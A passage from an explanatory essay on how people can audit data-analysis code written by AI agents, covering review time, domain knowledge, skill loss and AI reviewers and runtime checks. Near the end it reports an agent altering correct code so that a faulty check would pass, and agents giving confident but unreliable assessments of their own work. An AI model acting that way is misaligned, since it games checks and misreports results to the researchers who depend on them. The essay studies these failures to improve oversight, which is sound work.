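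Checking also took effort before anyone could judge anything. The same researcher wanted to inspect the outlines in napari, a familiar image viewer, and got a working view 24 minutes after the agent's first script for opening it failed. Eight participants had trouble following what the agent was doing. Between them, the ten biologists sent 100 requests, and the agent replied with 1,180 messages. A built-in AI reviewer added another 400. One biologist had to ask what `2>&1` meant. (It sends a program's error messages to the same place as its normal output.)

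Hugie and colleagues did not check whether the analyses were correct, so it remains unknown whether the biologists who read more code caught more errors.

### The hours in 1,500 lines

The time it takes to find each error by reading a whole script depends on the script's length, the reader's speed and the share of errors the reader finds. The table below is for a script of 1,500 lines and assumes that the reader finds half of the errors, as in the earlier calculation for a two-hour audit. It ignores false alarms. The speeds and the detection rate are illustrative round numbers, not measurements.

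| Lines read per hour | Hours for the script | Hours per error found, if 20% of scripts are wrong | Error rate above which reading saves time, if a missed error wastes 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 7.5 | 75 | 15% |
| 400 | 3.75 | 37.5 | 7.5% |

At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need most of a working day to read the script. The agents that Kohler and colleagues tested wrote and ran their code in well under an hour per paper, on average. An average Kosmos run executes 42,000 lines, which would take 210 hours to read at the same rate.

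Reading faster helps only if the reader still finds as many errors. If going from 200 to 400 lines an hour cuts the share of errors found from a half to a quarter, finding each error still takes 75 hours, and more errors are missed. Even a second reader who works independently can find only half of the errors the first missed, so the second 7.5 hours yields half as many new errors as the first.

One respondent to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues was reviewing a paper with about 2,000 lines of code and thought it would be "hopeless" to locate an error in the code. The respondent described the problem to ChatGPT, which found the faulty lines immediately. But an auditor usually doesn't know beforehand that something is wrong, as this respondent did.

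Defensive code makes each line take longer to check. Suppose a script looks for a column called `age`, then for one called `AGE_YRS`, and fills in 40 if it finds neither. Someone who knew the file would have written a single line. The reader of the longer version has to find out which of three cases applied. Ten independent checks with two outcomes each allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ routes through a script, although only one of them produced the reported number. If the execution log shows which route the script took, the reader can ignore the others for this dataset, which can save a lot of time.

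### When the amount of code doubles or triples

Commercial software provides evidence of what happens to code review when AI multiplies the amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. Output meant the number of *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting them.

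By April 2026 the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61. The larger changes may have done more, so the increase doesn't show that AI pads its code.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention and spread it over more code.

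The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they caution that the measure misses some defects. A steady reversal rate would be even less reassuring for research code. When commercial software breaks, customers complain and someone reverses the change, but the code for a sleep study can report 0.03 hours instead of 0.59 without visibly failing.

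Reviewers on other software projects face similar pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey with 239 valid responses, in which 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. AI-written pull requests were typically less likely than others to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who submits the changes than with whether AI wrote them.

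Research groups already do little code review. Only about a third of respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey used it regularly. In a laboratory without reviewers, probably no one will read the extra scripts an agent writes.

### Reading only the filters, joins and formulas

A reader could save time by going straight to the filters, joins and model formulas instead of reading all 1,500 lines. Much of a long script may load libraries, format tables and draw graphs.

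Several findings support this shortcut. In the audit of DS-STAR, 72% of the silent errors came from analysing the wrong part of the data or transforming it wrongly. Cui and Alexander traced most differences to data preparation. In the eye study, the missing eyes and the wrong injection count came from errors in a filter and a formula. Gu and colleagues also recommend that analysts learn common operations, such as filtering, sorting, merging and averaging, because participants in their study examined these closely.

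All of this is indirect. It suggests where errors tend to be, not how many of them a reader who looks only there will find. If we take the 72% at face value, though, we can compare the costs. Suppose that the relevant lines and their surroundings come to 150 lines, and that the reader takes them slowly, at 100 lines an hour. If the reader again finds half of the errors in the lines they read, the two approaches compare as follows:

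| | Selected lines | Whole script |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of reading | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Share of all errors found | 36% | 50% |
| Hours per error found, if 20% of scripts are wrong | 21 | 75 |

The shortcut takes much less time per error found. Reading the whole script takes six more hours and finds another 14% of the errors, which works out to about 214 hours for each additional error. The extra reading is worthwhile only if a missed error would waste more time than that, as it would when a laboratory is about to start 1,000 hours of follow-up experiments.

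The 72% may not hold for other agents or tasks. In the Eurostat experiment, wrong filters caused most of the silent errors only when the model had no information about the datasets. So the shortcut could become less effective as agents get better information about the data.

The shortcut also depends on recognising the relevant lines. Searching a script for the word "merge" will miss a join that uses another command, and some filtering has no line of its own. The regression in the sleep script, for example, automatically leaves out anyone whose hours of sleep are missing. The shortcut might also miss the code that substitutes made-up visits for a missing file, since that code is neither a filter nor a join.

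Working backwards from the reported number avoids some of these problems. The reader finds the line that prints the number, then the lines that create each variable it uses, and continues until they reach the data files. They skip the code for unrelated graphs but still see the made-up visits, because the number depends on them. This takes longer than looking only at filters, joins and formulas, and in the sleep script the reader would still have to read all eight lines, because they all contribute to the result.

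Tracing the number backwards can't reveal a step that the agent left out, so the reader also has to check the script against each item in the plan. This adds little time if the plan is a page or two long.

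## Whether programming skill suffices without knowledge of the field

An auditor who knows Python and has the plan can find the faulty join in the sleep script without knowing anything about sleep. If most errors were like this, a laboratory could give its scripts to any competent programmer, and auditors would be much easier to find than if they also had to know about fisheries or eye disease.

### The argument that it suffices

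The claim that programming literacy is enough rests on an argument in three steps:

1. The code contains every choice made in the analysis.
2. A reader with programming literacy can say what each choice is.
3. Anyone who can say what a choice is can judge whether it is right.

Code is often a fuller record of an analysis than the published paper, as Kohler and colleagues found when they compared the two. But it doesn't contain the steps an agent left out or the choices people made before there was a data file, such as what to write down during fieldwork.

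The second step holds better for single lines than for whole scripts. In *Hitting the Wall*, a study of spreadsheet errors, Panko (1996) cites experiments in which people inspecting program code caught only about half of the errors. AI agents also write a lot of code for simple jobs. In the Bluecology blog post *Vibe coding with AI agents is not for scientists*, an ecologist describes asking GitHub Copilot for a statistical analysis and getting a whole script, with custom functions and loops, just to load seven R packages. The ecologist expects hundreds of lines like that to overwhelm a typical R user.

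More programming skill or more time would help with both problems, but neither would help if the third step is false. That step seemed safe to assume in the sleep study only because the plan already contained the right answer, so the reader just had to compare the script with the plan.

### Nights without turtles

The same ecologist asked an agent to calculate the mean number of turtle nests per night. A field team had monitored nesting every night for three months but recorded only the nests it saw, so a night without nests had no row in the data. The agent divided by the number of dates in the file. The ecologist had to add the empty nights as zeros before the mean could be compared across years or sites.

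The post gives no nest counts, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the season lasted 90 nights and the team recorded 180 nests on 60 of them. With one row per nest, the script could be as short as this:

```python
nests = pd.read_csv("nests.csv")
per_night = nests.groupby("date").size()
print(per_night.mean())
```

The script counts the rows for each date, averages the counts and prints 3.0. The correct mean is 180/90 = 2.0. Every line does what it appears to do, so a programmer could describe each one accurately and still approve the script.

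The error is worse than a constant overstatement, because it depends on how often turtles nest. The script's answer equals the true mean divided by the share of nights that had a nest:

| Beach | Nests | Nights with a nest | Script's mean | Mean over all 90 nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 60 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 90 | 30 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Beach B has half as many nests as Beach A, but the script returns the same number for both. Its mean number of nests per date can't fall below 1, however rare the turtles become, because every date in the file has at least one nest. A monitoring programme that relied on the script could miss most of a collapse in the turtle population.

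A programmer who opened the file might notice 60 dates spread over 90 days and wonder about the gaps. But the programmer couldn't tell from the code or the data whether the team had gone out on the other 30 nights. If the team had stayed home, nobody would know how many nests those nights had, and 3.0 would be the correct mean for the nights the team monitored.

The answer depends on a fact about this particular monitoring programme. A turtle biologist from another country wouldn't know it either, and a programmer could learn it by asking the field team one question, but would need a reason to ask. Someone who has worked with count data would probably think of the zeros, while a reader who sees three correct lines of code has little reason to ask about them.

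So the third step of the argument fails when the plan doesn't state the answer. If the plan had specified "total nests divided by all 90 monitored nights", a programmer could have found the error in a minute.

### Errors that depend on an industry's conventions

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) reports small experiments that isolate this problem, although with AI models as the readers. In each experiment, models reviewed five short Python functions five times each, without a specification. Each function had one planted bug.

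The first experiment used textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error and a wrong rule for leap years. Claude found the bug in every run. The second experiment used code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular business. At first, the comments in the code stated these conventions, so Claude could compare the code with them. Zietsman replaced the comments with neutral ones and ran the reviews again. Claude found the errors in an insurance premium, a tax calculation and an aircraft maintenance schedule in all five runs, and an error about share ownership in four of the five.

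Claude never found the fifth error, which was in a function that interpolates interest rates. Given rates of 2% for one year and 4% for three years, the function draws a straight line between them and gives 3% for two years. The bond market's convention is log-linear interpolation, which draws the line through the logarithms of the rates and gives $\sqrt{2 \times 4} \approx 2.83\%$. In all five runs, Claude questioned whether the inputs were sorted but declared the implementation correct.

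A third experiment used five new functions and four reviewers: Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q.

| Task of the function | Reviews that found the error |
|---|---|
| Calculate an electricity bill | 20 of 20 |
| Assign a time to the gas industry's trading day | 17 of 20 |
| Validate a ship's identification number | 15 of 20 |
| Calculate an aircraft's reserve fuel | 5 of 20 |
| Validate the order of a patient's diagnosis codes | 0 of 20 |

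The last function broke the American medical coding rule that an external-cause code can't be the principal diagnosis. No model identified the rule or anything close to it. The fuel function swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini noticed the swap in every run, but Claude defended the swapped values as the official ones in all five runs.

These results give little indication of how often people would find such errors. The reviewers were language models, and they checked only a few functions, with bugs that Zietsman planted to test the hypothesis. The functions covered finance, transport, energy and medical coding, and none came from a scientific study. The bond-market result rests on one function and five runs of a single model.

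They are still a good counterexample to the third step, because Claude could read Python functions of this length but approved the wrong interpolation. A human programmer who has never worked with bonds has no better basis for catching the mistake, and has probably read less about finance than Claude. But a person can look up the convention or ask a colleague, and someone who works on a bond desk would presumably spot the mistake at once.

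The experiments also give some support to the view that programming skill is enough. Several errors about business conventions left traces that a reader could notice without knowing the business. Zietsman points out that programmers often distrust a fixed 365 in a date calculation, and that the tax error shows in the pattern of the arithmetic. Even an unused import in the gas function helped Amazon Q, whose detections fell from five out of five to two out of five when Zietsman removed it.

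For each function, Zietsman also wrote a test that stated an input and the required output, and these tests caught every bug. Zietsman acknowledges that the comparison is unfair to the reviewers, because the tests targeted errors whose location was already known. Still, the tests illustrate how people who lack knowledge of a field can use someone else's. Once somebody has written down the right interpolation for one pair of rates, a person who knows nothing about bonds can check the function.

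### Marketing professionals without the code

Many researchers are in the opposite position, knowing what the analysis should do but unable to read the script. Auslander (2026), in *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, observes that language models have let laboratory biologists and clinicians with limited computational training adopt advanced methods.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people like this in business. They recruited ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science, and showed them eight AI analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical television company. Each task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes. The participants had to restate the method in their own words before judging it, and the best three earned a $6 bonus on top of their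 $8 pay.

The ten participants did not consistently catch any of the flaws, and there were serious ones that none of them caught. In one task, which was to explain sudden peaks in sales, the AI ignored seasonality, including the effect of holidays. Most participants missed this even though it is basic knowledge in marketing. In another task, the AI searched for the best marketing strategy but considered only spending levels the company had already tried. Nobody objected that a company can spend more on advertising than it has before.

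The participants found a variety of real flaws, including technical ones. They were better at noticing wrong steps than missing ones. They also raised some false objections. One participant thought a model should have more data for testing than for training, which is the reverse of normal practice.

In a second survey with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu split the explanations into separate steps. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Eight of nine participants noticed this when the explanation had separate steps, compared with five of ten in the first survey. Only four of nine noticed it when the explanation also listed alternative methods for each step. On some other tasks, participants who saw the alternatives found more flaws, so the best format is far from clear. The groups were also small.

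None of the participants saw any code. Virk and Liu had also corrected the explanations to match what the code did, which real users can't count on. The study therefore tested whether participants could judge an accurate description of an analysis, which is easier than auditing code, and most did poorly even at that. It didn't test whether domain knowledge is enough for a code audit. Participants might have done better with data from their own company, because they would have remembered the sales peak on a missing holiday.

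The form of the information seems to have been part of the problem. Several participants wanted graphs and concrete numbers instead of a measure of statistical error. People who know a field may find it easier to question a strange result, such as the reversed hazard ratio in the eye study, than to spot an error in a paragraph about methods.

### Statistics as a third skill

A programmer and a turtle biologist could check a script together and still miss a statistical mistake. Statistical knowledge overlaps with programming and biology, but many good programmers have never fitted a regression, and many good biologists do it by rote.

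Seascapemodels' *AI agents can create convincing ecological models* (2026) summarises a test in which four language models each carried out three fisheries analyses ten times. One analysis related the number of fish to features of their coral habitat. The researchers gave the agents detailed specification sheets but deliberately left out a standard check for *collinearity*, which is when two or more predictors rise and fall together. The predictors were strongly collinear, but none of the agents checked. The models they built ran without trouble, and the results looked coherent.

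Collinearity matters because a regression can't easily tell apart two causes that always occur together. With two predictors whose correlation is $r$, the uncertainty of each estimated effect grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

compared with uncorrelated predictors. At $r = 0.9$, the factor is about 2.3. One kind of coral could then appear to have no effect on fish simply because it grows alongside another kind. A programmer would see a correct regression command, and a marine biologist might accept the result as a finding about coral.

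In the same test, the two Claude models repeatedly made a mistake when estimating how much catch a fishery gets from each young fish. They wrongly applied natural mortality to the youngest age group, which changed the estimates. The specification sheet explicitly ruled this out, so a programmer with the sheet could have found the error, even though it seems to be one that only a fisheries scientist would catch.

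The table groups errors from this and earlier sections by the skill that exposes them. The last column lists what a plan would have to state for a programmer to find each error alone.

| Error | Skill that exposes it | What the plan would have to state |
|---|---|---|
| The filter drops 18-year-olds | Programming | Include everyone aged 18 or over |
| The script makes up visits when a file is missing | Programming | Nothing |
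| The join repeats people who worked several shifts | Programming | Count each person once |
| The model applies mortality to the youngest fish | Knowledge of fisheries | No natural mortality in the first age group |
| The mean leaves out nights without nests | Knowledge of how the team collected the data | Divide by all 90 monitored nights |
| The function interpolates rates in a straight line | Knowledge of bond markets | Use log-linear interpolation |
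| Nobody checked for collinear predictors | Statistics | Check for collinearity |
| One patient's visits are in both training and test data | Statistics | Keep each patient's visits together |
| Every gene looks significant because of `~0` | Statistics | No single line would be enough, because the reader has to know what the coefficients mean |
| "Hours of sleep" contains hours in bed | Knowledge of how participants kept their records | No line would help, because the code is correct |

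With a good plan, a programmer can find many errors of statistics or subject matter. Someone who knows statistics and the subject has to write the plan, but only once, and several programmers can then use it to audit any number of scripts.

Checking code against a written plan has limits. The people who know a field best may not write down what seems obvious to them. An ecologist who has spent three months on a beach could easily ask for "mean nests per night" without imagining that anyone would leave out the nights with no nests. And if the plan is wrong, code that carries out the wrong analysis will pass the check.

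The middle column is a judgement about individual cases. An experiment in which people with different skills looked for the same errors would be better evidence.

### What spreadsheet experiments found

No known experiment varies both programming skill and domain knowledge among people reading AI-written analysis code. The closest one used spreadsheets. In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993) asked 30 accountants and 30 business students to look for up to two planted errors in each of six small spreadsheets. Some participants were experienced with spreadsheets and others were not.

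On average, participants found only about 55% of the errors, even though the errors were simple and conspicuous. Those with both accounting and spreadsheet expertise found the most errors and took the least time. Accountants were better than the others at finding accounting errors, which is consistent with the table above. People with spreadsheet experience found formula errors faster than novices but did not find more of them.

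If that result held for analysis code, experienced programmers would have no advantage even in finding the errors that seem to call for programming skill. It probably doesn't hold for long scripts, because a novice can follow a simple sum in a small spreadsheet but not 1,500 lines of Python with two unfamiliar libraries. The result is still a reason not to assume that experienced programmers audit code thoroughly, and it is consistent with the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, in which experience made little difference to the checks people reported.

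A second experiment raises more doubt about code audits in general. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996), Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues had 113 business students search for eight errors. Some students could refer to the formulas and others saw only the final numbers, which is roughly the difference between auditing code and checking results. The researchers found no discernible benefit from seeing the formulas.

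One possible reason is that a reader can recalculate many spreadsheet totals from the numbers on the page, but not a hazard ratio calculated from data on 5,978 eyes. Still, the experiment shows that giving people access to the workings isn't enough to make them find more errors.

Checking can be hard even when it requires no domain knowledge. Panko gave 72 business students a problem that anyone could understand, pricing the construction of a wall, and 38% of their spreadsheets contained an error. More than half of the errors were omissions. The most common omission was forgetting that each crew had two workers, which the instructions stated. Of the 19 students with faulty spreadsheets who then tried to correct their own work, only three succeeded.

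Panko suggests that people may be worse at checking their own models than other people's, because the thinking that caused a mistake may also keep them from noticing it. A researcher reading an agent's script may avoid this problem because they didn't write it. But if their own vague request caused the error, they may miss it for the same reason.

### Whether people who delegate coding can still audit it

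Programmers have usually learned to find errors by making them in their own code. If agents write most of the code, future auditors will get less of that practice.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised experiment as part of a programme run by Anthropic. Fifty-two regular Python users completed two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar library for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. All participants then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

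The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.01). That is about 15% of the total, but the paper describes it as 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The AI group was not significantly faster.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. An auditor needs both skills. Shen and Tamkin think the gap varied because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, while both groups read a fair amount of code. If so, people who rely on AI might still be able to describe a script but become less able to notice what is wrong with it. This breakdown was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

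How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The four who left all of the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, and another four, who repeatedly asked it to fix or verify their code, averaged 24%. The two who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result averaged 86%. The groups were small and people chose their own approach, so the differences may be due as much to the people as to the approach. But the last approach is close to reading a script for an audit, so auditing might help to preserve the skill.

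In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, a reply to the paper, Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when an AI does it, but objects to wider conclusions for several reasons. About half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the AI's code by hand, and the others were about 25% faster than the group without AI. GPT-4o was also out of date by the time of the study. And if people finish more tasks, they may learn more in total even if they learn less from each. Someone who learns 75% as much per task learns the same amount overall by doing a third more tasks.

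The last objection is weaker for auditing than for software development. Goedecke expects faster engineers to gain breadth and perhaps lose depth, and finding a subtle error in a long script takes depth. But the experiment measured how well people learned something new in about an hour. It did not test whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have, which also matters for auditors.

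*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 29 students who used AI with 26 who didn't. The AI users wrote better code, scoring 0.89 out of 1 versus 0.69, but remembered less about it. Twelve of them couldn't recall a single line of their own submission, while only one student in the other group couldn't. The gap in memory was the same 48 hours later.

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which developers compared their work with and without AI. With AI, they stepped through code with a debugger less and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs, but people who have lost track of a program's purpose may misjudge how many bugs they miss.

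These studies make it plausible that delegating coding to AI weakens the ability to check code, at least for people who are still learning. However, none of them had anyone audit a data analysis, and they don't show how large the effect is for an experienced analyst. A laboratory that wants auditors in ten years could reasonably ask its students to write some analyses without AI.

### Auditing in pairs

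Few people have all the skills in the table, so two people could share the audit. Whether the second person should be another programmer or a specialist in the field depends on the kinds of error in the scripts.

Suppose that finding a share $d$ of the errors requires knowledge of the field, and that a programmer can find only the rest. Suppose also that each reader finds half of the errors within their reach. Two programmers working independently then find $0.75 \times (1-d)$ of all errors. A programmer and a specialist find half of each kind, and therefore half of all errors, so they find more than two programmers do when $d$ is above one third. Virk and Liu's results suggest that the specialist may find less than half, so the last column assumes a quarter.

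| Errors that take knowledge of the field | Found by two programmers | Found by a programmer and a specialist who finds half | Found by a programmer and a specialist who finds a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| 40% | 45% | 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% | 50% | 35% |

Nobody has measured $d$ for real research, and it falls as plans become more detailed. The calculation also somewhat overstates how well the two programmers would do, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

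It also leaves out the main benefit of a mixed pair, which is that they can talk to each other. In the turtle case, neither the ecologist looking at a mean of 3.0 nor the programmer looking at the code would have reason to suspect an error. But if the programmer says "the script averages over the 60 dates in the file", the ecologist can answer that the team went out on 90 nights. The programmer has to describe each choice in a short sentence, preferably with a number. If the programmer only said "the script calculates the mean number of nests per night", the ecologist would approve it and the error would remain.

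*AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (Thareja, Ruth and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which computer scientists used Claude Code to reproduce a genomics study with ten stages of analysis, and a biologist corrected the work. The agent wrote all 27 scripts, but it ran some analyses on reduced datasets, which made the results statistically meaningless. It also put genes in the wrong functional categories, chose unsuitable statistical tests, and couldn't work out what order to run scripts in when the original authors hadn't recorded it. Thareja and colleagues think several of these errors would probably have passed as valid without the biologist.

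The project reportedly took about 10 hours of the researchers' time, compared with roughly 60 for doing the work by hand, although the second figure is the team's own guess from similar projects. The project didn't include a comparison with a team of programmers alone, so it is impossible to tell how much the biologist added.

Working together helps with writing analyses too, at least in spreadsheets. Panko reports from an earlier experiment that business students working alone made errors in 5.5% of cells, while teams of four made errors in 2.0%. Accounting and finance students working alone made errors in 3.1%. They were all building spreadsheets, not auditing them, but the figures suggest that extra people can make up for some missing expertise.

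The genomics project also had an unusual advantage, because one of its co-authors had worked on the original study and other researchers from that study reviewed the results. A laboratory auditing its own analyses often has the same advantage, because the people who collected the data may work nearby. An outside auditor, such as a journal's data editor, usually has only the files and any documentation the authors wrote.

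## AI reviewers, runtime checks and restricted tools

Few people have all the skills an audit requires, and auditing a long script takes them hours. Software could do part of the work. A second AI could review the finished code, or a program could check each operation while the analysis runs. The AI that writes the analysis could also build it from tools that experts have already validated, which would leave less new code to audit.

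### A trial with and without ChatGPT

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of AI as an auditor's assistant. They divided 288 researchers into 103 teams at seven one-day events between February and November 2024. Each team received a published social science article with its data and code. It had seven hours to reproduce selected results by running the code, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up. The organisers had picked studies with coding errors that they knew about but had not made public.

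Human-only teams could not use any AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, the data or the code themselves. The organisers relied on these teams' honesty for this.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 31 (94%) | 32 (91%) | 13 (37%) |
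| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 29 (88%) | 30 (86%) | 22 (63%) |

A major error is one that could affect the claims being tested, such as a mistake in how the code defines the outcome. The human-only teams found 56 major errors, the AI-assisted teams 26 and the AI-led teams 8. After adjustment for differences between events and teams, AI-assisted teams found on average about one fewer major error than human-only teams, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

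ChatGPT therefore made no measurable difference to re-running the code, but the teams that had it found fewer of the errors that matter most. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the AI too much or felt less responsible for the result. The details fit this explanation only partly. AI-assisted teams that sent ChatGPT more prompts found more errors, though the difference was not statistically significant. AI-assisted teams also found as many errors in data preparation as human-only teams. They found fewer errors in the regression and fewer mismatches between numbers in the code and the article, but neither difference was conclusive on its own.

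In later discussion groups, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work. The measured times show no such gain.

The trial also gives a rare estimate of how many errors people find. The average team missed 85% of the errors the organisers knew about. AI-led teams missed 15 percentage points more than human-only teams, which implies that the human-only teams missed nearly four in five. The earlier calculations that assume a reader finds half of the errors may therefore be optimistic. If a reader finds only about a fifth, each error found takes more than twice as many hours. But the teams had to fit three tasks into seven hours, could leave early, and became co-authors regardless of how well they did, so a motivated auditor might do better.

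People wrote all the code in this trial, and the AI was ChatGPT with GPT-4 or GPT-4o. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), mentions that the reasoning model o1-preview was available at the later events but couldn't process files. The 37% is almost certainly out of date, since the agents that Kohler and colleagues tested in 2026 could redo whole analyses in minutes. It is harder to guess how the gap in major errors would change, because a better AI finds more errors itself but people may also check its work less.

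An auditor could try to get the benefit of both by reading the script and writing down any objections before asking an AI for its own, though the trial did not test this order.

Even a mediocre AI could be useful where there would otherwise be no check. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 for reproducing one study at ten leading economics journals. If an AI handled the easy re-runs, the journals could spend that money on the difficult ones, but re-runs alone would leave most coding errors in place.

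### Two agents that review each other

More recent evidence about AI reviewers comes from software projects, not randomised trials. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, 2026) describes eight cases in which researchers used agents to repair, speed up or rewrite scientific software, mostly for biology. According to OpenAI's summary of the same title (2026), five projects used only OpenAI's agent Codex and three used Codex with Claude Code. OpenAI employees coordinated the report, the teams volunteered their own projects, and nobody independently reproduced all of the results, so the report can show how agents fail but not how often they do.

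One project was MHCflurry, a program that predicts which fragments of a protein the immune system's T cells are likely to recognize. Its developers wanted to move it from the machine-learning library TensorFlow to another, PyTorch, without changing its predictions. Claude Code worked on the task alone at first, but subtle numerical differences persisted. The developers then added a second agent, Codex, and had one agent write while the other reviewed, switching roles when the work stalled. Between January and March 2026, the agents changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files. The new version's predictions closely matched the old ones on 315 test cases.

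The developers report that the two agents caught different errors, which is the reason to use a second model. But they also found that a review could lead the author agent to write unnecessary code, which introduced new bugs. Getting the predictions to match took, in their words, "a great deal of questioning and sanity checking by a human". They did not compare the two agents with one agent reviewing its own work for the same length of time, so part of the improvement may have come from more rounds of work.

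The project also had an advantage that most new analyses lack, because the old program in effect served as a reference analysis. It supplied the correct prediction for every test case, so the developers could tell when the reviewers had missed something.

The check can also be wrong. HelixForge is a program that inserts known mutations into real DNA sequencing data so that other researchers can test their methods on the data. During its development, one check reported an imbalance between reads from the two DNA strands, but only because the check had used a sample of the reads. Li and colleagues describe how the agent responded by changing a part of the program that had nothing wrong with it.

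An agent that treats every failed check as a fault in the code can break a correct script to make it pass a faulty check, so someone has to review the checks as well as the code. Someone also has to verify objections from AI reviewers, because an agent may act on a false objection as readily as on a true one.

In seven of the eight projects, people decided whether the work was correct, and the agents' own assessments were not reliable evidence that it was finished. Philip Ewels, who led a project to rewrite quality-control software for gene sequencing, never let the models judge their own accuracy. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* quotes him describing agents as "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss". The exception was a project that sped up a program for simulating DNA data. The agent built its own tests, but the output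 had to stay identical to the last byte, so checking it required no judgement.

### Checking each operation before it runs

A check doesn't have to come from another language model. *Fail Loudly*, which contains the audit of DS-STAR, presents a system called RADAR that checks operations during the analysis. A language model still decides what the question means and which operations would answer it. A separate program, called the runtime, carries out those operations and compares them with what it knows about the data. This works as follows:

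1. Before the analysis, RADAR examines the files and records what each one contains and how much of it was inspected.
2. The model submits each operation in a fixed format. For a database query, it has to name the input tables, the command and the table that will hold the result.
3. The runtime compares the query with its records. It rejects a column name that doesn't exist in any of the input tables, for example.
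4. If there is a conflict, the runtime refuses to run the query and returns the reason, the evidence and hints for a revision. Otherwise it runs the query and records the columns and the number of rows in the result.
5. The model revises the query or continues with the next one.

Suppose the model writes a query for rows where the country is "United States", but the file contains only "USA" and "Canada". An ordinary script would return an empty table or, if the filter listed several countries, leave out the American rows without an error. The runtime can reject the query and return the two country names in the file.

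It does so only if it has seen every value in the column. If the column has $d$ different values and the runtime's list $L$ contains $|L|$ of them without repeats, the rule applies when

$$0 < d \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |L| = d$$

where $\tau$ is the longest list the runtime will produce. The first hundred rows of a file may not mention the United States, but that doesn't prove that the remaining rows don't either. Without a complete list, the runtime skips the check.

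The runtime also stops queries that combine two tables without specifying which rows belong together, as in the example where two top-five rankings became 25 rows. The model then has to name the matching column or explicitly request every combination.

Despite the paper's title, the model can try again after a rejected query, and the researcher may never learn about the conflict. When a query runs but returns no rows, the runtime only warns the model, because an empty result can be correct.

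Both systems in the table used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 1,054 tasks.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that delivered nothing | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Silent errors as a share of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformations, as a share of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection, as a share of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |

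RADAR made 29% fewer silent errors, mostly because it made fewer mistakes in transformations such as joins. Errors of scope hardly fell, and they made up more than half of the silent errors that remained. This is because RADAR leaves the model to interpret the question. A program can detect that two tables have no matching column, but deciding whether to include only adults or everyone requires understanding what the question means.

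Good information about the data prevented at least as many silent errors as RADAR's checks did. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 when the checks, feedback and automatic repairs were switched off, and to 409 when RADAR kept these but started without evidence from inside the files. The metadata card helped in a similar way in the Eurostat experiment.

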